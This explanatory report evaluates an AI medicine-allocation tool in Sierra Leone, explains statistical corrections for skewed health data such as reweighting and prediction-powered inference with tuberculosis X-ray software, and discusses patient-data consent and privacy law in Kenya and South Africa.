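Only one round of deliveries had a proper comparison group, because the government extended the system to every district in the third quarter of 2023, the last quarter in the data. If some control clinics had already received shipments planned with the tool, the comparison would tend to understate its effect. To get evidence from the national rollout, the team compared 36 products allocated with the tool to 26 that the agency or others still allocated by existing methods. Consumption of the products allocated with the tool rose by 18% relative to the others.

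That comparison also helps answer the objection that the same DHIS2 reports trained the model and measured its success. If clinics had just started recording more of what they dispensed, recorded consumption of both sets of products should have risen. The comparison can't rule out that donors happened to send more of the tool's 36 products, and nobody independently counted stock at the clinics.

After the trial began, more than half the consumption records from the control districts were missing for 20 of the 36 products. The share missing sometimes differed greatly between the trial groups.

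| Records missing after the trial began | Control districts | Districts with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Oral rehydration salts | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Oxytocin (for bleeding after birth) | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Misoprostol (same use) | 70.7% | 75.4% |
| Iron tablets | 83.4% | 54.2% |
| Ciprofloxacin (an antibiotic) | 67.9% | 22.3% |

The team found no clear overall effect of the tool on how much data was missing. When they kept only products with similar gaps in both groups, consumption rose by 18%. They also filled the gaps using three methods, which gave increases of 15%, 21% and 27%. The 27% estimate deserves the least weight because its method capped each missing value at the shipment calculated by the spreadsheet or the new tool, which may build some of the tool's advantage into the data. The effect persisted in all of these checks, which is reassuring.

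Consumption is also only an indirect measure of health. Higher consumption means less unmet demand, provided that clinics don't hand out medicines people don't need. The team found no clear evidence in the monthly totals that well-stocked clinics did this or that poorly stocked ones rationed. Adjusting for the small effects they did estimate reduced the rise from 19% to 16%. Substitution between similar medicines, such as oxytocin and misoprostol, made little difference.

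The trial did not measure illness or deaths, so the researchers inferred the health benefit from standard figures for each medicine, cautiously using the lowest. They calculated a cost of $5.24 for each year of healthy life gained, which implies about 69 such years annually. They counted only the cost of the server, but including their time, travel and training sessions would make the first years much more expensive.

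Stockouts fell by 4.6%, which could be due to chance. The system doesn't aim to minimise the number of stockouts, because an agency could do that by sending nothing to a few busy hospitals and keeping every small clinic full. The number also doesn't change if a hospital runs out in week ten instead of week six, although the hospital has treated many more patients.

### Who gained

Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university's business school, describes the facilities with the 32% rise as serving "poorer, more remote populations" with chronic stockouts. The study used a much looser definition, counting a facility as under-served if it had run out of at least one product since 2020. Judging by the numbers of observations, about 77% of facilities qualified. The larger effect in this group would imply little gain, or even a loss, among the remaining 23%, as one would expect if the tool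 moved surplus stock to places that needed it.

Consumption rose by 16–19% at rural facilities, but the clearest difference was by facility size. It rose by 36% at hospitals and larger health centres and by 10% at small health posts, though the latter estimate is uncertain. The agency wanted to favour larger facilities because patients rely on them. In *Behind the Paper*, one of the researchers recalls wondering whether to put rural clinics first, then finding on field visits that small clinics were often unreliable or closed. Favouring larger facilities is defensible for the current quarter, but over several years it could create another feedback loop. Patients have even less reason to visit a health post with empty shelves, and its low consumption then justifies smaller shipments. The population-based forecast should slow this, but it can't make up for a lack of nursing staff.

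### What other countries could copy

Most African countries already have the main data and software they would need. DHIS2 is in use in 53 of 54 countries, and 16 use mSupply, the warehouse software that supplies Sierra Leone's stock figures. Population maps and travel-time data are free. Without machine learning, a ministry could apply the stock equation, exclude stockout months and compare its shipments with a population-based forecast. Given the results of the historical test, it should probably start with these steps and add a more complex model only if that model does clearly better.

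The institutions are harder to copy. One agency in Sierra Leone decides where the free medicines go. The tool would be much less useful in a country where clinics buy their own supplies or several donors run separate deliveries. The agency also sets a clear goal of minimizing unmet demand, whereas the Rwandan payment formula was designed to reproduce past spending.

Staff had to accept the system too. According to Knowledge at Wharton, officials feared that it would replace them or leave them to take the blame for its mistakes. Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, the study's first author, spent weeks training them in person and designed the web application to resemble their old spreadsheets. She is now working with officials in Somaliland and Taiwanese partners on a similar approach, which will test how well it works outside Sierra Leone.

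### Since the national rollout

The government now owns the software and by 2026 was using it for more than 70 products. Researchers estimate that the system covers two million women and young children, but that figure includes everyone eligible for the medicines, whether or not they received them.

There is little evidence of how well the tool has worked since 2023. CHIBE's *AI tool helps get needed medicine throughout Sierra Leone*, an August 2026 summary from a research centre at the same university, repeats the trial's results and adds no newer ones. The effect has also become harder to measure, because no districts still use the old method and fewer products remain for comparison as the tool takes on more.

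Reports on deliveries give a partial picture. Concern Worldwide's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* describes distribution in mid-2025. Teams in Moyamba and Bombali used motorbikes, canoes and ferries to reach 189 health units within five days at the height of the rains. Teams in Kambia and Western Area Urban struggled with fuel delays, storm damage to storage space and internet failures that affected the supply system. Problems like these can keep medicines from reaching clinics even when the allocation is right. In July 2026, Sierra Leone's Ministry of Health announced satellite internet for 300 facilities, which may help more of them report on time.

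The larger constraint is supply. The government made no allocation in the last quarter of 2023, just after the rollout, because donors had not provided enough medicine. A new nationwide distribution began in November 2026 with British support (Kamuskay, 2026, *Sierra Leone Begins Nationwide Distribution of Free Healthcare Medicines*). But the programme needs about $48.7 million a year, and the ministry is struggling to maintain supplies (Kamuskay, 2026, *Health Minister Unveils New Free Health Care Medicines for Mothers and Children*). UNICEF notes that salaries take up 75% of the 2026 health budget and that medicine shortages persist, especially in primary care.

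Better allocation helps most when the national stock roughly matches what facilities need, as it often did when the researchers designed the system. If donors cut supplies far below that, most clinics will run out however the agency divides the stock, and consumption will fall even if the tool works perfectly. The agency could not tell from DHIS2 totals alone whether the cuts or the tool had caused the fall. It could find out by sending people each quarter to count stock and interview patients at a few dozen randomly chosen facilities.

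## Correcting a large skewed dataset with a small random sample

Visiting a few dozen randomly chosen clinics would give Sierra Leone's medicines agency far less data than DHIS2 does, but the agency could use both. A small random sample can show how wrong a large dataset is, and sometimes it can correct the error. If the dataset has too few people from some groups, analysts can give extra weight to the people it does include from those groups. If an AI tool has mislabelled people, analysts can measure its mistakes on a random sample and adjust the total.

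### Reweighting by known population shares

In the invented district described at the start, a chatbot for parents had records on 300 of the 600 town children but only 20 of the 400 village children. Vaccination coverage calculated from those records was 87%, while the true figure was 70%. Reweighting, also called post-stratification, takes three steps.

1. Divide the records into groups whose true sizes appear in a census or another outside source (here, town and village).
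2. Give each record a weight equal to the group's true size divided by its number of records. A town child gets 600 / 300 = 2, and a village child gets 400 / 20 = 20.
3. Take the weighted average. With 90% of the town children and 40% of the village children vaccinated, this is (0.6 × 90%) + (0.4 × 40%) = 70%.

The answer is exactly right, but less precise than you would expect from 320 records. Twenty village children represent 400, so the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, close to that of the health officer's random sample of 100.

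When a census publishes separate totals for age, schooling and district but not for every combination of them, analysts can use raking. They adjust the survey weights to match the age totals, then the schooling totals, which slightly upsets the match on age, and repeat until all the totals match. *Mobile phone survey estimates of perinatal mortality in Malawi* describes a survey that used raking for education, household size and wealth, because filling quotas for such traits by dialling random numbers would have taken too long. The target shares came from Malawi's 2015–16 DHS, so the weighting depended on an older household survey.

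### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Simple weights work badly when a group has only a few records. Multilevel regression with post-stratification is a way around this problem. *Harnessing population diversity* credits the method to the statistician Andrew Gelman and his work on election polls.

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from traits such as age, schooling and district. The model estimates a level for each district but pulls districts with few records towards what their traits would predict.
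2. Use the model to predict the outcome for every combination of traits, such as women in their twenties with primary schooling in one rural district.
3. Multiply each prediction by the number of such people in the census, add up the results and divide by the total population.

In a simplified version, the pull in the first step is

Group estimate = w × group's own average + (1 − w) × prediction from its traits, where w = n / (n + k)

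- n is the number of records in the group.
- k is larger when groups with the same traits tend to be alike.

If k is 20, a group whose traits predict 50% coverage but whose own records show 80% gets an estimate of 56% with 5 records and 77% with 180. This prevents five unusual families from deciding a district's figure, but it also makes a small district with unusual health look ordinary.

### Whether recorded and unrecorded people are alike

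Both methods assume that, within each group, the people in the records are like the people outside them. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", an unhelpful name because the chance of being missing can still depend on any trait used in the weights. *Estimating HIV prevalence from surveys with low individual consent rates* points out that all the usual corrections make this assumption.

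Suppose that village families in the invented district who use a chatbot are more willing to vaccinate, so that 16 of their 20 children are vaccinated. Coverage is now 89% in the raw records and 86% after reweighting. True coverage is still 70%, so reweighting has removed 3 of the 19 points of error.

In *Can mobile phone surveys accurately measure the coverage of maternal healthcare services*, Kuo, Kante and colleagues (2026) compared Mozambique's 2022 DHS with two phone surveys of women. One used phone numbers from COMSA, the national mortality programme, and the other dialled random numbers. The team raked both phone surveys by age, schooling, province, household size and urban or rural residence. This corrected the makeup of the samples. In the random-number survey, for example, the urban share fell from 84% to 38%, almost the same as in the DHS. But the health figures were still far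 too high.

| Women with at least four antenatal visits | COMSA numbers | Random numbers | DHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 76% | 85% | 48% |
| Rural women | 75% | 84% | 41% |
| Women with no schooling | 71% | 88% | 33% |
| Women with secondary schooling | 78% | 87% | 69% |

The assumption fails in the row for women with no schooling. Those reached by phone were more than twice as likely to report four visits as those DHS teams interviewed at home, so giving the phone respondents more weight could not bring the total down to 48%. Data on wealth might have helped, but Kuo and colleagues had none. Some women may also have given more flattering answers by phone, which weighting cannot correct.

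The assumption can hold for one outcome and fail for another. In *Measuring under-5 mortality and fertility through mobile phone surveys*, Sánchez-Páez, Masquelier and colleagues (2023) used DHS data from 34 countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, to compare women who owned a phone with all women, after reweighting the phone owners by age, schooling, residence, wealth and marital status. For deaths of children under five, the difference was larger than chance could explain only in Nigeria. For births per woman, the correction failed in 12 countries. One reason is that phone owners were often more likely to use modern contraception than non-owners of similar wealth and schooling. This test is cleaner than the one in Mozambique because everyone had the same kind of interview, but it is easier to pass because it assumes that every phone owner would answer a survey.

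Phone surveys often reach one person per household, usually its head. In Uganda, 6% of respondents to a 2020 survey were aged 15–24, compared with 38% of adults. In *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys*, Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg (2021) estimated each adult's probability of being the respondent in Uganda and three other African countries. They then weighted people by the inverse of that probability, so someone with a one-in-ten probability counted ten times. This brought the averages closer to the population's, but most still differed by more than chance would explain, even for traits used to build the weights. The margins of error also grew. The researchers conclude that surveys should pick an adult at random within each household.

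An illness can determine who is missing from a survey that measures it. *HIV status and participation in HIV surveillance* suggests that some people refuse an HIV test because they fear confirming an infection or having others learn of it. Weighting by age and district can't correct for this if people with HIV refuse more often than uninfected people of the same age and district. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* analysed surveys from seven African countries, where 84% of participants gave blood, using a model that allows for such refusals. The model's estimates differed from the weighted ones by up to 5% in Lesotho, though the model also requires assumptions.

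A small random survey can test the assumption if it asks each family whether it uses the chatbot. If users and non-users in the villages turn out to differ, the ministry can drop the weights and use the survey for everyone outside the records:

Coverage = f × average in the records + (1 − f) × survey average among people outside the records

Here f, the share of children in the records, is 32%, and 89% of those children are vaccinated. A random survey of 100 children would include about 68 who are not in the records, of whom about 61% are vaccinated. The combined estimate is (0.32 × 89%) + (0.68 × 61%), or 70%, with a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 9 from the survey alone. The improvement is small because most children are outside the records, and records that covered only 5% of children would reduce the margin by almost nothing.

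### Prediction-powered inference

Reweighting also can't correct wrong records. Dianou, Masquelier and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring adult mortality from mobile phone surveys*, asked people in Burkina Faso, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about deaths among their siblings. Even after reweighting, the adult death rates were about half of what UN estimates implied. The team mainly blamed mistakes about ages and dates, and thought uneven phone ownership mattered less.

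An AI tool's wrong labels cause the same kind of trouble, but a ministry can correct the total if it obtains true values for a random few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method:

Corrected average = average of the AI's answers for everyone + average of (true value − AI's answer) in a random subsample

Prediction-powered inference requires no assumptions about how the AI works or how accurate it is. It measures the AI's errors on a random sample of the population being studied, whereas verbal autopsy calibration takes its error rates from other deaths. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists estimating disease prevalence as one of the method's standard uses.

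Suppose software reads chest X-rays of 100,000 adults and flags 3.0% of them as having tuberculosis. The ministry picks 1,000 of these adults at random, whatever their X-rays showed, and sends their sputum to a laboratory. (The numbers are invented, and the example treats the laboratory as always right.)

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 964 | 970 |

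False positives make up 1.8% of the subsample and missed cases 0.6%, so the average correction is 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2 percentage points. The corrected rate is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8%.

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is approximately

√((FP + FN − (FP − FN)²) / n) = √((0.018 + 0.006 − 0.012²) / 1,000) = 0.49 points

- FP is the share of false positives.
- FN is the share of missed cases.
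- n is the number of people with laboratory tests.

But the laboratory tests alone also give 1.8%, since 18 of the 1,000 people were ill, and their standard error is √(0.018 × 0.982 / 1,000) = 0.42 percentage points. The ministry would get a more precise estimate by ignoring all 100,000 X-rays. The software made 24 mistakes in a group with only 18 ill people, so the correction is noisier than a simple count of the ill.

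### How accurate the AI has to be

As a rule of thumb, the method helps with a yes-or-no diagnosis only if the AI makes fewer mistakes than there are cases, which means more than half of the people it flags must be ill. In the example, only 40% are.

*PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version that avoids most of this problem:

Corrected average = average true value in the subsample + λ × (AI's average for everyone − AI's average in the subsample)

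*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (2026) explains that setting λ to 1 gives the original method and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. The best value depends on how closely the AI's answers follow the truth, and here it is about 0.39. If the subsample happened to contain 36 flagged people instead of 30, it would probably contain a few too many ill people as well. The tuned method would lower the estimate by 0.39 × 0.6, or about 0.23 points, while the original would lower it by 0.6 points.

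The table shows the standard errors for better software, with 18 ill people per 1,000 in every case. The tests alone give a standard error of 0.42, so the software helps only where the standard error is lower.

| False positives per 1,000 | Missed cases per 1,000 | Original method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

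With the original software, tuning makes 1,000 tests worth about 1,340. The software in the last row would make them worth more than 4,000.

With few tests, the tuned version can still be less accurate than using the tests alone, because analysts have to estimate λ from those same tests. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that for bell-shaped data, it helps only if the correlation between the AI's answers and the truth is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tests. That is 0.2 with 27 tests and about 0.03 with 1,000. The correlation in the example is 0.5, above both thresholds, but the formula is only a rough guide here because data with 18 cases and 982 non-cases are far from bell-shaped. A ministry can calculate beforehand how many tests it needs, using the free software that comes with *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

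If the X-rays come first, the ministry can get a more precise estimate from the same 1,000 tests by choosing whom to test. It could draw 160 people at random from the flagged group and 840 from everyone else. About 40% of the first group and 0.6% of the second would be ill, so the estimate is (3% × 40%) + (97% × 0.6%) = 1.8%. The standard error is 0.29 percentage points, lower than with the tuned method, because testing a flagged person provides much more information. This is stratified sampling, which survey statisticians used long before AI.

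### AI reading of X-rays in tuberculosis surveys

National tuberculosis surveys are the closest that African health ministries come to this design. WHO's *National tuberculosis prevalence surveys* (2025) recommends visiting randomly chosen areas, typically with 30,000–100,000 participants in total. Each adult answers questions about symptoms and has a chest X-ray, and those with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray give sputum. Software can score each X-ray, usually from 0 to 100, and the survey team sends everyone above a chosen threshold for testing. A case counts only if a laboratory confirms it, so the software's false positives add to the laboratory's workload but don't inflate the prevalence estimate.

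Mozambique's 2018–19 survey used a threshold of 40. WHO calculated what other thresholds would have done with the same X-rays.

| Reader | X-rays flagged | Sputum samples to collect | Confirmed cases among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, threshold 40 | 4,561 | 13,680 | 74 |
| Software, threshold 50 | 2,345 | 9,828 | 69 |
| Software, threshold 60 | 1,113 | 7,728 | 62 |
| Software, threshold 70 | 542 | 6,812 | 51 |
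| Human reader in the field | 746 | 5,480 | 51 |

A low threshold makes sense for a survey that tests everyone it flags, since raising it to 70 would have halved the samples but missed 23 more cases. The same threshold would badly mislead a ministry that used the number of people flagged as its count of the sick. Raising the threshold from 40 to 70 would cut that count by 88%, though just as many people would be sick.

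Even at a cutoff score of 70, only 9% of the people flagged had confirmed tuberculosis, far below the 50% that the original version of prediction-powered inference requires. By these figures, the tuned version would improve the estimate only about as much as running 6% more tests, though using the full score instead of a yes-or-no flag might do somewhat better. For a disease this rare, X-ray software is more useful for choosing whom to test than for estimating how many people have it.

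WHO calculated that a threshold of 40 caught 96% of the cases the survey found. But people with low scores and no symptoms gave no sputum, so nobody knows how many of them were ill. Kenya's 2016 survey had the same problem, and only 14.5% of the participants whose X-rays researchers later analysed had given sputum. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* finds that most studies of this software have the same weakness. Testing a random sample of the people below the threshold would give the ministry the missed-case rate it needs for any correction.

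A lower threshold narrows the gap. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports that a programme in rural South Africa started with a threshold of 25 and confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of 9,914 people. Of the 99, 79% had no symptoms and gave sputum only because of the software's score. A radiologist had judged 19 of the 99 X-rays normal.

Accuracy also varies between groups of people. Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, ran the Kenyan X-rays through newer software and used a statistical model to account for people without sputum tests. At a threshold of 55, the software would catch an estimated 95% of cases and correctly clear 83.3% of people without the disease. That is good for screening, but the software would flag about 17% of adults, while the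 survey estimated prevalence at 0.56%. False alarms were most common among older people and those who had had tuberculosis before. A ministry that ranked districts by flagged X-rays would therefore tend to overestimate current tuberculosis in districts with more people from these groups.

Thresholds don't carry over between products. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on South African X-rays and found that suitable thresholds differed notably, even between versions of the same product. WHO therefore suggests that an expert read about 1,000 pilot X-rays without seeing the software's scores. If the expert would refer 28% of people, the team sets the threshold so that the software also refers 28%. The team repeats the exercise after the first five areas. Because this method matches the software to an expert's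 judgement rather than to laboratory results, it helps to plan the workload but doesn't measure how many cases the expert and the software would both miss.

### What measurement costs

Kenya's survey had a budget of more than $5 million, or over $16,300 for each case it found, according to *Sequential adaptive strategy for population-based sampling of a rare and clustered disease* (2020). Organising the work in the sampled areas took 38% of the budget and transport another 9%. Software that reads X-rays does little to reduce these costs, because a team still has to bring the X-ray machine to the village.

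A survey looks cheap compared with the spending it guides. WHO puts the median budget of 35 national tuberculosis surveys since 2007 at $2.9 million. The median cost, spread over the recommended ten years between surveys, was 1.3% of the country's annual tuberculosis funding. A typical survey would therefore pay for itself if its results made that funding just over 1% more effective. The share reached 9.4% in one country and tends to be higher in small countries, where a survey is harder to justify. The budgets also measure cost imperfectly, because some leave out the salaries of government staff and others include the full price of equipment that clinics use afterwards.

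Devex reported that the cancelled American contract for the DHS was worth about $47 million a year for the whole programme. Sierra Leone alone needs slightly more than that each year for its free medicines.

A cheaper option is to use a few sentinel sites, where staff repeatedly take detailed measurements. African tuberculosis surveys cost about $50,000 per sampled area on average. At that price, ten sites would cost $500,000 a year, or about 1% of the cost of Sierra Leone's free medicines. Counting stock and interviewing patients should cost much less, because it doesn't require the X-ray machines used in tuberculosis surveys.

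Few sites give less information than the number of people suggests, because neighbours tend to have similar health:

Equivalent random sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

- n is the total number of people measured.
- m is the number measured at each site.
- r is how alike people at the same site are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical).

If the correlation between people at the same site (r) is 0.02, measuring 100 people at each of ten sites gives about as much precision as a simple random sample of 340. Measuring 20 people at each of 50 sites gives about as much as a sample of 720, but requires more travel. The ministry also has to choose the sites at random. Data from a few large hospitals picked for convenience may show that a disease is spreading, but can't be used to correct a national total.

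### Checks before acting on a dataset

A ministry can do most of the following checks with a census, a recent survey and a few weeks of an analyst's time. The third and fourth need new fieldwork.

1. List the people who could not have entered the data, such as those without phones, and compare everyone else with the census by district, sex, age and schooling. Weights cannot represent a group that has no records.
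2. Use the weighted data to estimate something that a good survey has already measured. A miss as large as the one in Mozambique should rule out using the data for the level of any similar service. A match is weaker evidence, because the same weights can work for child deaths and fail for births.
3. Add a question to the next household survey about whether the family uses the clinic or app that supplies the data. Then compare users with non-users of the same age, schooling and district.
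4. If an AI assigned the labels, obtain true values for a random sample that includes people it did not flag. Count its mistakes and compare them with the number of real cases.
5. Store the software version, the threshold and the type of machine with every record. After an update, run a batch of old images through both versions before comparing one year with the next.
6. Work out the allocation twice, using the low and high ends of the corrected estimates. If the same districts come first both times, the data are probably good enough for that decision. If the order changes, measure the districts that swapped places before moving any money.

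## Consent to the use of patient data for policy

Household survey teams ask permission before they take blood or record answers. Clinics and chatbots collect records to treat or advise individuals. Most patients never hear about it when a ministry later uses those records for planning, which is called secondary use because its purpose differs from the care that produced the records.

A patient who agrees to an HIV test has consented to care. Researchers who want to use the result in a study normally need the patient's separate consent or a waiver from an ethics committee. Governments often use patient data for planning without asking for consent, because they rely on a different legal ground. In most countries, doctors must report cholera cases whether or not the patient agrees, and the law lets health authorities use some other records for public health, official statistics or tasks that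 parliament has given them.

### Broad, dynamic and opt-out consent

Under specific consent, the traditional standard in research ethics, a person agrees to one study after hearing what it involves. This is poorly suited to records that a ministry may use for decades in ways nobody has thought of yet. With broad consent, the patient agrees once to a range of future uses, such as "research and health planning", and a committee decides which uses fall within it. With dynamic consent, the patient gets a message about each new use, usually on her phone, and can change her answer. An opt-out scheme includes everyone who has had a chance to object and hasn't.

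Crowded clinics lack the time to obtain informed consent. If a nurse sees 60 patients a day, spending five minutes telling each one how the ministry might use their record would take five hours. The explanation is likely to shrink to a line on the registration form, which a mother with a feverish child will sign so that she can see the doctor. An opt-out system takes less of the nurse's time, but patients who can't read an English poster won't learn from it that they can opt out.

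Dynamic consent involves little work for the nurse but a lot for the patient, who needs a phone, the ability to read and the patience to deal with messages about data. If silence counts as refusal, the only records left will be those of the connected, educated minority who already dominate digital data.

Shared phones make it harder to obtain consent safely. Sekati's *AI bias in sexual and reproductive health* describes AI chatbots in Nigeria and Kenya that give guidance on sexually transmitted infections. If a woman uses one on her husband's phone, he may have tapped "I agree" instead of her. If the service later messaged that phone to ask whether it could reuse her questions about gonorrhoea, he would learn that she had asked them. Asking her once, during the conversation, and storing no phone number would be safer, but she would then have no easy way to withdraw consent.

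### What Kenyan law requires

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) defines consent as "express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed". Patients must give it through a statement or a clear action, so silence is not enough, and an opt-out scheme would need another legal ground. The organisation that holds the data must prove that the patient consented. The patient can withdraw consent at any time, but that doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, so a model trained on her record before she withdrew could presumably stay in service.

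Consent is only one of the Act's grounds for processing data. Section 30 also permits processing that is necessary for a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, any task of a public authority, or statistics and scientific research. Only a health care provider, someone working under its responsibility, or a person bound by professional secrecy may process health data, but the Act treats a public health need as enough to meet this further condition. Section 53 treats reuse for statistics or research as compatible with the original purpose, as long as the data serve no other purpose and nobody publishes them in identifiable form.

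A ministry that counts malaria cases from clinic records can probably rely on these provisions without asking patients for consent. Patients still have the right to know how an organisation will use their data and to object, but the organisation can override an objection if it shows a compelling interest.

The rule for children is stricter, perhaps by accident. Section 33 requires a parent's or guardian's consent for any processing of a child's data. The section exempts only services that exclusively provide counselling or child protection. A 16-year-old would need this consent to ask a chatbot about an infection, unless the chatbot qualifies as one of those services.

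Kenya's *Digital Health Act* (2023) deals more directly with planning. It sets up a national health data bank for purposes including assessing public health needs, disease surveillance and health system planning. It also makes the health minister legally answerable, as data controller, for research and planning. Section 31 requires health care providers to get consent before processing sensitive data, except when they provide a service under the Public Health Act and other statutory requirements. A patient can withdraw consent by telling the provider, but the provider may already have sent her record to the national bank, and section 31 does not specify what happens to that copy.

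*The Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025*, which the minister issued in the Kenya Gazette in April 2025, set out what an applicant needs to get data from the national system.

| Data requested | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|
| Records that identify patients | A data-sharing agreement and each patient's written consent |
| Records for research | Approval from an ethics board, a national research licence and, where it applies, approval from the minister or county |
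| De-identified records for surveillance, planning or evaluation | A written request and a fee |

Anyone who receives data must apply again before using them for something new. These rules are reasonable but have two weak points. The duty to use de-identified records covers surveillance and planning but not "public health needs", which the 2023 Act lists as a separate use. Officials could therefore argue that they may look at names when they assess those needs. The regulations also count a record as de-identified even if someone separately stores a key that links it back to the patient.

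Kenya has another safeguard in *The Data Protection (General) Regulations*, published by Kenya Law. An organisation has to assess the risks before it reuses personal data on a large scale or links datasets collected for different purposes, as a national health data system does. If the regulator doesn't respond to the assessment within 60 days, the organisation may go ahead. A project could therefore proceed without review because the regulator is understaffed.

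In July 2024 the High Court declared the Digital Health Act unconstitutional, partly because parliament had not adequately involved the public, according to ICJ Kenya's *Joseph Enock Aura v Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Health and 11 Others* (2024). The minister appealed, as Kenya Law's *Cabinet Secretary, Ministry of Health v Aura & 13 others* (2024) records, and the government has continued to apply the Act. The High Court also cited public participation among its grounds for annulling Kenya's health agreement with the United States, according to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026). Kenyan judges have in effect required a collective form of consent, in which the public has a say in the rules even if individual patients can't decide how their own records are used.

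### South Africa's rules

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 allows organisations to use health data for statistics or research without consent if the use is necessary and serves the public interest, or if asking everyone would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In the second case, the organisation must also guarantee that it won't intrude too far on people's privacy. Under the National Health Act of 2003, health care providers who want to use identifiable records for research need permission from the patient, the head of the facility and an ethics committee. They don't need these permissions if the records don't identify anyone.

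South African and Kenyan law differ most clearly in what they count as anonymous. South African law treats information as de-identified only if nobody could link it back to a person by a reasonably foreseeable method. A record would probably fail that test if the key identifying the patient were kept in another office, but it would pass under Kenya's 2025 regulations.

### Why removing names is not enough

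Suppose a clinic serves 5,000 people whose births are spread evenly over 70 years. There are about 51,000 possible combinations of birth date and sex (70 × 365 × 2). The chance that a given person shares hers with nobody else is

(1 − 1/51,100)^4,999 = 91%

In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that birth date, sex and postcode were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Anyone who knows a neighbour's date of birth could therefore usually pick out her record from data that includes these details, even if it carries no name.

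Many rural clinics record only an approximate year of birth, which makes patients somewhat harder to identify. In the same example, about 36 people would share each combination of birth year and sex. But a date of visit or a rare illness can still reveal who a patient is. If the records show one woman in her fifties with breast cancer, neighbours who saw her leave for treatment in the capital will recognise her.

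Totals can reveal people too. Statistical offices often hide counts below five, but if a district reports 40 patients on HIV treatment and three of its four clinics report 12, 15 and 11, readers can work out that the fourth clinic's hidden count is two. To prevent this, the ministry has to hide a second clinic's figure. Small, remote places, which other sources often miss, then disappear from the published data.

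A statistic that identifies nobody can still harm a group. If a ministry correctly reports that 30% of adults in a fishing village have HIV, employers in the next town may turn away anyone from the village, including the 70% who are uninfected. Individual consent does not prevent this harm, because employers may also turn away villagers who refused to share their records.

In 2010 researchers published the genomes of four San men from southern Africa. The men had agreed to take part, but San leaders complained that nobody had consulted them and that some of the published conclusions about their people were insulting. In 2017 San organisations in South Africa issued their own code of research ethics, which asks researchers to bring their proposals to the San Council first.

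### HIV data on criminalised groups

Gay men, sex workers and people who inject drugs have much higher rates of HIV than other adults. A ministry with no figures on these groups is unlikely to budget for HIV prevention and treatment for them. But in Kenya, sex between men carries a prison sentence of up to 14 years, and police could use the patient list of a clinic for gay men to identify suspects.

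Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, argue that people may avoid testing and treatment if they fear that the police, immigration officers or employers could use their health records. They want explicit legal barriers to prevent this. They also warn of "function creep", in which a system built to track one disease is gradually used for other purposes.

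A study from Nigeria suggests how strongly fear can keep people from seeking health care. Sheree Schwartz and colleagues were following about 700 men who have sex with men when the country tightened its laws against same-sex relationships in January 2014. Men reported being afraid to seek care at 25% of study visits before the law and 38% afterwards. Reports of avoiding care rose from 20% to 28%. The cause was a criminal law, not a database, but a database that the police could search would give the same men another reason to stay away.

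In 2015 Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, ordered officials to collect data on schoolchildren with HIV. The High Court ruled the following year that listing the children by name violated their right to privacy. Later, groups representing gay men, sex workers and people who use drugs refused to accept fingerprints or other biometrics in a national HIV survey, and the organisers dropped the idea.

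A ministry can estimate the size of a hidden group without collecting names. In one common method, outreach workers hand out 500 distinctive key rings at places where sex workers meet. A separate anonymous survey then asks sex workers whether they received one. If 12.5% did, there are about 500 / 0.125 = 4,000 sex workers in the city. Nobody could use the estimate to make an arrest, but its accuracy depends on the survey, and surveys often have trouble reaching people who hide.

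An AI model trained on chatbot conversations might guess which users are gay, producing a list of people who never said they were. Kenya's Data Protection Act classes any data that reveal sexual orientation as sensitive, which should cover an accurate guess. A wrong guess could be just as dangerous for the person, who would have no reason to suspect it existed.

### How refusals change the figures

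Suppose that 20% of patients opt out of a national dataset, and that 10% of them have a condition found in 5% of everyone else. The dataset shows a rate of 5%, but the true rate is (0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 6%. In general

Reported rate − true rate = share who opt out × (rate among those who stay − rate among those who leave)

Here that is 0.2 × (5% − 10%), or −1 percentage point. Among 100,000 patients, the ministry would expect 5,000 cases when there are 6,000. If it counted only the cases in the dataset, it would find 4,000.

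The ministry can't see the 10% rate among the people who opted out. If it knew nothing about them, the district's true rate could be anywhere from 4%, if none of them had the condition, to 24%, if all of them did. Opt-outs also distort comparisons between districts. A second district with the same true rate but no opt-outs will report 6% while the first reports 5%, so it will look sicker and may get more medicine than the first, where patients trust the government less.

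Asking for active consent can distort the data much more. When Canadian hospitals set up a stroke registry in the early 2000s, they needed consent from patients or their families, and only about half of the patients were enrolled. Of those in the registry, 7% died in hospital, compared with 22% of those left out. Many of the sickest patients were unconscious or died before anyone could ask them. A health planner who relied on the registry would have thought stroke was far less deadly than it was.

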